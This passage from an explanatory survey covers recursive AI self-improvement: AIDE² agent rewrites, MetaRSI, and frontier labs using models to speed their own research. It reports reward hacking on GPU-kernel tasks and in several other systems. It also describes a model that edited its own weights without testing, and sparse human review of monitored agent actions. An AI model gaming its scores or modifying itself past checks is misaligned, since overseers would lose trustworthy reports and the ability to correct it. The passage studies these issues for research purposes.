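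The inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent used the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model's weights changed. The outer agent, a commercial research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, ran the outer loop throughout the main run. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next step edits. But the rewritten agents did none of the editing, so the improver stayed fixed during the main run, much as in AlphaEvolve.

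### Eight days and 99 rewrites

The main run lasted eight days. It began with a stripped-down version of AIDE, an older Weco agent, and produced 99 proposed rewrites. The system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which raised the highest grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

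The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. Chen and colleagues calculated how many would be accepted if every proposal were as good as the original and the grades differed only by chance. The first proposal would have a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the second a 1/3 chance, and so on. Over 99 proposals, these chances add up to 4.2 acceptances on average, and about one run in nine would have seven or more. The three AIDE² runs accepted 13 rewrites in total, or 4.3 per run.

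The system chose the rewritten agent for its high score on these tasks, and chance also inflates the highest score. Comparing it with the human-built agent on the same tasks therefore favors the rewritten agent. Results on other tasks are much better evidence.

### What the rewrites changed

The agent from step 85 differed from the starting agent in three main ways.

One change was to the agent's search method. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single early draft. The new agent uses five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewriting. It chooses among them with a standard formula that favors strategies that have done well or have been tried only a few times. Every five steps, it also continues from its best solution with a different strategy, which can help when the current one has stopped making progress.

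The agent's memory also changed. The starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, so the prompts kept growing. The new agent uses a short summary, and adds up to three recent error messages when at least 15% of its attempts have crashed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can afford more attempts.

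The remaining changes were meant to make the agent's results more reliable. The agent now reminds its model that private data will decide the score. It also has a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs and found that the rule had never affected which solution the agent chose.

The agent also repaired a scoring script that failed on all its test cases whenever one of them crashed. The repair was legitimate, and Srikanth and colleagues note that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it, but the repair may account for part of the rise in the grade. It also shows that the agent's code could affect its own private scoring, so a less legitimate change might have affected it too.

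Many of the rejected ideas were also standard methods, such as keeping separate populations of solutions that occasionally exchange members, or taking a majority vote among several answers. The agent repeatedly noted in its analyses that voting spent money that could have paid for more attempts.

### Results on new tasks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. ALE-Bench consists of optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench of improvements to research code. In the WeatherBench 2 task, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the main run. Higher scores are better:

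| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

Both rewritten agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark, so the main run produced real improvements. The comparison with the human-built agent is less clear. On FML-Bench, the difference is well within the margin of error. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent did no better than the stripped-down one, so it was a weak standard for comparison. The weather result comes from one task with three attempts per agent. Both rewritten agents found the same kind of change in all three, while each of the other two found a comparable solution at most once.

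The new scaffold also helped other models. With a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench using the agent from step 85, more than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored with the starting agent (1796). On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and Fable 5 did about equally well with either agent.

### Less reward hacking

Selecting agents by a score can favor those that exploit it, as happened with EURISKO's H59 and in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Srikanth and colleagues therefore measured reward hacking on speeding up GPU kernels, a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put each kernel into a program that trained a neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster on its own but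 lost over half of that speedup during training or crashed.

The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for both the agent from step 47 and the human-built agent, and 32% for the final agent, from step 85. With only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the fall from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 cases to 12. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three cases, which could easily be chance. The measure also counts kernels that were too specialized for the test, so it measures whether a speedup was useful rather than whether an agent meant to cheat.

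The reminder about private data may have helped, but Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrites caused the drop. Self-improvement doesn't always have this effect. In Chenyu Zhou's self-play experiment, which Chen and colleagues discuss, the share of a model's answers that its own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Chen and colleagues also describe a robot-learning system by Jiaming Wang in which the agent learned to stop exactly on the boundary that counted as reaching the target, and never completed the main task in 123 rounds. AIDE² probably made this kind of exploitation harder by grading its agents on data they could not see.

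### How to measure a second-order gain

None of these results show whether a rewritten agent is better at rewriting agents. To define that ability, let G(s, I) be the average gain on held-out tests when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. A new improver has a second-order gain on s if:

G(s, I_new) − G(s, I_old) > 0

Both terms must refer to the same system. In an ordinary run, the system and its improver change together, so the later improver works on a different system from the earlier one. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems with equal scores. Any improver adds 0.1 to system A and 0.8 to system B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good, though both improvers are equally skilled. A better improver could also look worse if it started with a system that had little room to improve.

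Repeating the run would not solve this, because each improver would still work only on its own system. Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which both improvers start from the same system with equal budgets, as proposed earlier for the spam-filter tuner. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they moved Hyperagents' meta agents to a new subject.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues call their version the ignition test. They reason that self-improvement can accelerate only if a rewritten agent runs the outer loop better than the agent that discovered it. They used the agent from step 47 to run the outer loop in three runs and the human-built agent in three others. All six runs lasted 50 steps and began with the step-47 agent as the one to improve.

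The highest grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The step-47 agent came close to its final level after about 20 steps, whereas the human-built one took about 40. A better improver might well produce this pattern, but three runs per agent were too few to establish it, given how much the runs varied. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and claim only that the step-47 agent was not obviously worse.

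A ceiling on the task grades may have hidden a difference between the improvers. The main run ended at 0.778, and the averages in the ignition test were within 0.004 of that. If Gemini 3 Flash can't do much better on these tasks with these budgets, a good improver and a mediocre one would reach about the same grade. The speed of improvement would then be more informative than the final grade.

The comparison also leaves out the starting agent. The human-built agent produced the step-47 agent, but the step-47 agent's code descends from the starting agent. A tie with the human-built agent is therefore compatible with a large second-order gain over the starting agent, or with none. Testing the starting agent in the outer role would help determine whether there was a gain.

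### Noise and cost

Chance affects this test at several levels. The same research agent can approach the same task differently each time, and the same finished solution can get different scores. If a lucky grade makes a worse agent look like the best so far, every later step builds on that agent. Each run of 50 rewrites also produces only one final grade for comparing the improvers.

Suppose the final grades of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01 and one improver is truly better by 0.005. Having an 80% chance of detecting that difference would take about 63 runs with each improver. At the main run's pace of about four days per 50 steps, 126 runs of that length would take roughly 500 days if done one after another. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. If the true difference were 0.01, about 16 runs with each improver would be enough.

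The final agents would also need testing on new tasks, because the outer loop chooses them by the same grade that the test compares. When researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates from Athanor, another system that Chen and colleagues examined, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones.

### MetaRSI's positive result

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of MetaRSI. Its rewritten improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. MetaRSI can create training data from a model's own attempts, edit the model's scaffold or train the model's weights. A scheduler decides the order of these steps and can revise the instructions for carrying them out. A higher-level agent reviews each round and then revises the scheduler's own instructions.

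The open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played all these roles, so the gains did not come from a stronger model's advice. The comparison was a proper swap test, in which both improvers started from the system that the first round had produced. The results are averages over five runs and four benchmarks, and the rewritten improver did better on all four:

| Benchmark | Extra gain from the rewritten improver |
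|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 1.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (software problems) | 1.7 points |
| GPQA-D-hard100 (science questions) | 2.6 points |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.3 points |

This is better evidence of a second-order gain than the ignition test, but the gain is small. The AIME set has 60 problems, so 3.3 points is at most two more correct answers per run. The improver had also learned from its first round on the same four benchmarks, so part of its advantage could be specific to them. Rewriting the improver used a separate budget, so the test doesn't show that the rewriting was a worthwhile use of resources.

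Tan and colleagues continued for five rounds, revising the scheduler on only one of the two paths:

| | Scheduler not revised | Scheduler revised after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in round 2 | 4.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in round 5 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Total gain after five rounds | 20.7 points | 26.2 points |

Only round 2 is a swap test, because after that the two paths worked on different systems. In later rounds the revised scheduler still gained more per round than the other path, which is encouraging because its system had already improved more. But the gains shrank on both paths, so progress did not accelerate even with the better improver.

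The shrinking gains don't seem to come only from the tests getting too easy, since the average score rose from about 40% to about 66% on the better path, leaving considerable room for improvement. Tan and colleagues call the loop a "closed amplifier" because a model that creates its own training data can learn to use its knowledge better but can't add to it. To keep improving, it would need outside information, such as documents, experimental results or expert advice. The higher-level agent that revises the scheduler also never changes, so MetaRSI still has a fixed procedure at the top.

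## AI companies that use their models to build the next ones

Each system described so far kept something important fixed, usually the weights of the underlying model. An AI company can change the weights too. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build the next Claude, and Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training slightly. One can therefore treat a whole company, including its staff, models and computers, as a system that improves itself, and ask the same four questions about it.

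### The company as the system

Between one model and the next, a company can change almost everything, including the training data, the network's design, the learning algorithm and the scaffold. Training then produces new weights. The staff can also replace the benchmarks and the goals. In the formula for the Gödel Agent, the scoring function and the goal had no time index, but a formula describing a company would need one for both.

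The supply of chips currently limits how many experiments an AI company can run at once, and people still decide which problems to work on.

Anthropic uses tests, models and people to decide which changes to keep. *When AI builds itself*, which covers the company's work up to May 2026, explains that an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Claude is therefore both a product of the development process and part of how that process is evaluated, so a blind spot it has when writing code could also affect its reviews.

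Testing whether a new model makes a company better at building the next one is much harder than testing a coding agent for similar gains. A clean comparison would need two copies of Anthropic, one working with last year's Claude and one with this year's. Nobody can do this, so the available evidence is less direct.

### Claude's share of the work

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that its records attribute to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the records miss some of its code and the remaining lines include files that ordinary programs generated. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026)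 gives a later figure from a securities filing.

A second estimate covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research and development (R&D) AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. To measure AI's share of R&D, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI leads the work, which means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

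The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company made the estimate:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail.
3. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

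In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

One weakness is that Claude was rating itself. A lenient rater could inflate both figures, though it would not easily produce such a large rise. The scale also measures who does a task, not how much the task contributes to the next model. For example, an engineer could hand over a hundred routine experiments but still make the decision that determines whether they were worth running.

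Supervision has become thin in places. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

### Why research speeds up less than coding

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Review also became a new bottleneck, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

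Engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law, which states that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes a share p of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by this factor:

1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a ten-day project consists of five days of coding, two of review, and three of planning and waiting for experiments. If coding becomes eight times faster, the project takes 5.6 days, making it 1.8 times faster overall. Even instant coding would make it only twice as fast. If coding is eight times faster but review takes four days because there is more code to read, the project is only 1.3 times faster.

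METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same eightfold increase. He assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025 and applies several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about value looks doubtful. Anthropic's staff now use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. That code is probably worth less per line than the code they would have written anyway.

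Researchers' own estimates of how much AI increases their output are inconclusive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a literal fourfold increase would be as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings, and calls that very unlikely.

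A separate survey by METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of 3 times, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work, possibly because some of the tasks people finished faster were not very important. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

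### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR then measured how quickly Anthropic's models were getting better, which avoids guessing how useful each line of code is. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

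The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in designing exams. The method places models and tests on the same scale. In its simplest form, a model of ability a passes a test item of difficulty d with this probability:

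p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This is the spam filter's formula with a − d in place of the score, so a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty passes it half the time. Because the method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, no model has to take every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Analysts detect acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to those after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 after it, the ratio would be 1.9. METR obtained that ratio for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

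The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased internal models make this reading hard to sustain.

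Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's estimate of AI's contribution to this acceleration is even less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace.

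Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind that 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, with the stated aim of withholding details that could help its competitors. METR wrote that it had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. METR was free to disclose that it had made redactions and to state its conclusions.

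The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic will consider the threshold met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated from the figures there that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.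 The index has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot show on its own which side of the threshold the company is on.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that if AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be making researchers more than twice as fast.

The first step separates better algorithms from larger training runs. Capability depends on the product of the two, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. To double total growth while computing power grows as before, the contribution from algorithms has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, their contribution has to grow 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's role.

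The second step takes into account that finding better algorithms requires both labor, L, and computing power for experiments, C. A standard economic model with equal weights gives:

rate of discovery ∝ √L × √C

If C continues on its past trend, labor has to become 4 times as productive to double the rate of discovery, and 9 times to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates the necessary speedup at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

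The answer depends heavily on weighting labor and computing equally. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 and computing 0.3, the range of 4 to 9 would shrink to about 2.7 to 4.8. Whatever the exact values, only part of the gain at each stage carries over to the next. According to the securities filing, Anthropic's engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cotra roughly estimates that the researchers sped up by a factor of 10, and the models improved about twice as fast.

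### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speedup. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

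About 12% of DeepMind's code changes needed no human help and 88% needed some, whereas Anthropic rated none of its measured R&D work as fully autonomous. These figures don't show which company automates more, because a code change can be a one-line fix while a research task may take days. The steady index is more important because it shows that AI can write most of a company's code without any visible change in the pace of progress.

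Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind was more positive in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. This could be consistent with the October report, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to do more of the work just to keep progress at its usual pace. But an interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, and so far only Anthropic has an outside estimate showing acceleration.

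In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", as ABC News reported. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also said that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. The intern's ability to do such long tasks is notable, but it would speed up OpenAI's research only to the extent that those tasks had been slowing it down.

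### What models can do in research

Anthropic runs one test that comes close to comparing improvers. It gives each model it releases the same program for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

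Like the swap test, this test starts the old and new improvers from the same system, and the newer one did far better. But the test covers only one kind of improvement. Anthropic cautions that the multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading them as speedups of real training.

Models can also handle longer tasks than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's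 data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because they could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way if the people whose times set the standard had been unusually fast or slow. That would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Choosing experiments is closer to the work people still do at these companies. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent carried the experiments out. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it carries over to real projects, it would ease one of the main limits on a company, because better-chosen experiments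 get more out of the same chips.

Anthropic tested whether its models could choose next steps in research better than its own researchers. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what came before, and asked it for a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. Choosing moments where the researcher had done badly favored the models. On 127 other moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

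In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

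### Where models still fall short

Models do much worse when nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's use of Claude to rate Claude.

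METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. This may be the most telling failure for self-improvement, because a system that improves models also needs a way to evaluate them. As long as models cannot design good tests, people have to decide what counts as a better model.

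*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses an experiment in which agents had to answer questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, without seeing the papers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept following approaches that had clearly failed and made poor use of feedback. This seems to conflict with TasteVal, where a model chose experiments better than experts did. One likely reason for the difference is that TasteVal supplied the tasks and an agent to run the experiments, whereas these agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

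### Which "self" is improving?

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. At Anthropic, one model writes code, another reviews it, people choose the direction, and training produces a different model. No single agent redesigns itself the way Yudkowsky's seed AI would. Salvaggio adds that agents with the same training tend to converge, and compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

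Some evidence supports the worry about convergence. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 software problems. On 23 of them, more than half the agents failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. But an AI company differs from a closed loop of identical agents because its staff disagree, its experiments produce new data, and it can learn from customers and from other companies' research.

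The usual reply to the objection is that the loop matters wherever its boundary lies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages: more capable models do more research work, which raises the total research effort, which produces more capable models. The model at the end need not be the same individual as the one at the beginning. Similarly, in human culture, the people who benefit from a discovery are often not those who made it.

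The reply is right about speed, but the existence of a loop proves little. As the computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press, companies have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Chipmakers have also long designed new chips on computers that run on older ones. The important question is how much of a gain in one generation carries through to the next, and METR's estimate bears on that.

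The boundary does matter for oversight. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that rules which check only for changes to a model's weights would miss a rewritten scaffold, which can make the same model more capable. They argue that a frozen model eventually reaches a ceiling that only new weights or a new design can raise, but they have not yet run the experiment that would test this. AI companies routinely train new weights, so the ceiling on any one model does not limit the company.

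## What the cases share, and what self-improvement requires

Asking the same four questions about each of the eight cases gives this comparison:

| Case | What can change | What stays fixed | What decides that a change is kept | Tested as an improver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML (AlphaEvolve) | Programs for other uses, part of its own prompt | Model weights, search method, scoring code | A scoring function, usually the user's | Only the evolved prompts, on one type of problem |
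| Meta-learning (DiscoRL) | The rule by which agents learn | The procedure that trains the rule | Reward in games | The rule, on new games; the procedure never changed |
| EURISKO | Heuristics, slots, a little other code | A small protected layer of code | Worth scores and Lenat's judgment | No |
| Gödel machine | All its software | Hardware | A proof that the change raises expected utility | No full version exists |
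| STOP | The improver's code | Model weights, tasks, scoring | Scores of the programs it improves | Yes, on ordinary programs but not on improvers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents | The agent's whole scaffold | Model weights, tasks, rule for choosing parents | Working code and benchmark scores | Hyperagents only; better than a weak original |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Model weights, the agent that does the rewriting | Scores on private data | Yes, with no clear difference |
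| AI companies | Nearly everything, including weights | In the short run, the supply of chips | Tests, models and people | Only indirectly, from the pace of progress |

Every working system in the table changes some layer and keeps another fixed. AlphaEvolve changes what it produces, DiscoRL changes an update rule, the coding agents change their scaffolds, and a company changes its next model. The fixed part nearly always includes whatever scores the changes, although a company can replace its own tests.

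A closed layer may be harmless at first but limit progress later. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. New tasks may need a different learning method, since one that improves reasoning may not help with fine motor skills. The agent may also outgrow the method, much as an athlete who has corrected the obvious mistakes needs subtler coaching. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chose its own tasks and did better than agents following an expert's curriculum, but it learned every new skill by the same fixed method.

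The cases also suggest seven things a system needs if it is to keep improving itself.

### A description it can change

A system can't deliberately change a part of itself that it can't read and write. It could only change that part at random, and random changes to code almost never help. The system's description of itself also has to be in a form where small edits make sense. EURISKO's changes to its heuristics mostly broke them until Lenat divided the code into short slots.

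A scaffold meets this requirement easily because it is ordinary text. Weights are much harder to work with. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that a model's weights are orders of magnitude too large for the model to read at once.

To improve itself, an agent must understand its source code as well as have access to it. Yampolskiy observes that people have access to their own source code in the form of DNA, but don't know how it produces their intelligence.

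### The ability to find good changes

STOP made its own improver worse when it ran on weaker models, and a newer experiment found a similar dividing line. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, let four models from one family edit their own weights between tasks in a text-based simulation of a household:

- The model with 2 billion weights did the tasks too badly for any test of an edit to be informative.
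- The 4-billion model ran tests, found no edit that helped and left itself unchanged.
- The 9-billion model stored its request for a test in a variable instead of sending it, then waited for results. It edited itself without testing, and the edit failed the final check.
- The 27-billion model found an edit that worked.

More freedom to change things therefore helps only a system capable of using it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This worked better than fixed procedures with a strong model but worse with a medium one. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a capable coding agent can repair its own scaffold, but a small or specialized agent needs a separate program to do it.

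### An evaluator that tracks real improvement

With a poor evaluator, a system keeps harmful changes and builds on them. Even a simple evaluator can be badly wrong. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested their own scoring program on correct fixes for 50 software problems, it marked 23 of them as wrong.

Some faults can't be seen when they are first introduced. Yampolskiy warns that they can accumulate until the system misjudges its later versions or breaks down. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of carrying a hidden fault, 100 changes have about a 63% chance of including at least one.

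Moser and colleagues showed that no test can judge every possible change correctly. This also follows from Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science. According to the theorem, no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Performs better than the current version" is such a property. The theorem still allows useful evaluators. Zhang and colleagues avoid the theorem's limit by judging only what a program does in a limited number of steps, as ordinary testing does.

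Deciding what to measure is often the bigger problem. In Yampolskiy's example, a change might make a program better at chess but worse at poker, and somebody has to decide whether that is an improvement. Liu and van der Schaar cite evidence that self-improvement loops become less effective when a model's ability to produce answers outgrows its ability to check them.

### Gains that carry over to improving

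A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Yampolskiy credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the extreme version of this worry, that the ability to design better software may not correlate with any of the abilities people would like to amplify.

The evidence so far is mixed. Hyperagents and MetaRSI became better improvers on a narrow range of work, but AIDE²'s ignition test was inconclusive. If gains don't carry over, each round begins with an improver no better than the last, and the process is ordinary product development.

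Speed alone may not be enough either. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) wondered whether a sped-up AI of average human intelligence would just get a lot of work done, while one at the level of a research scientist would begin to improve itself.

### Computing power for tests

A system usually has to run a changed version to find out whether it is better, and, as with the ignition test, small gains take a lot of testing to detect. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve about half their tasks. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between them 80% of the time, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, takes about 390 tasks per version. A 5-point difference takes about 1,570, and a 1-point difference about 39,000.

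Progress therefore takes more testing once the large improvements have been made. A system that can't run enough tests has to stop or accept changes on weak evidence.

### A stable goal

If the goal keeps shifting, changes made in different rounds can cancel out. A spam-filter tuner that favored speed in one round and accuracy in the next might remove a slow check and then put it back. The evaluator, however, can change while the goal stays the same. For example, a company may replace a benchmark that its models have nearly solved to keep measuring the same ability.

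Yampolskiy asks whether certain code, such as the goals and the part that verifies changes, would have to stay the same in every version, like the stretches of DNA that hardly differ between related species. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their model of a self-modifying program, such code can't protect itself. For any rule in the program, some sequence of changes rewrites it, and the same is true of the code that would veto the rewrite. Reliable protection has to come from hardware, other software or people outside the program.

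The proof shows that such a sequence exists, not that a system would follow it. To keep its goal, a system would also have to establish that its successor's reasoning is sound, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult.

### A supply of new changes

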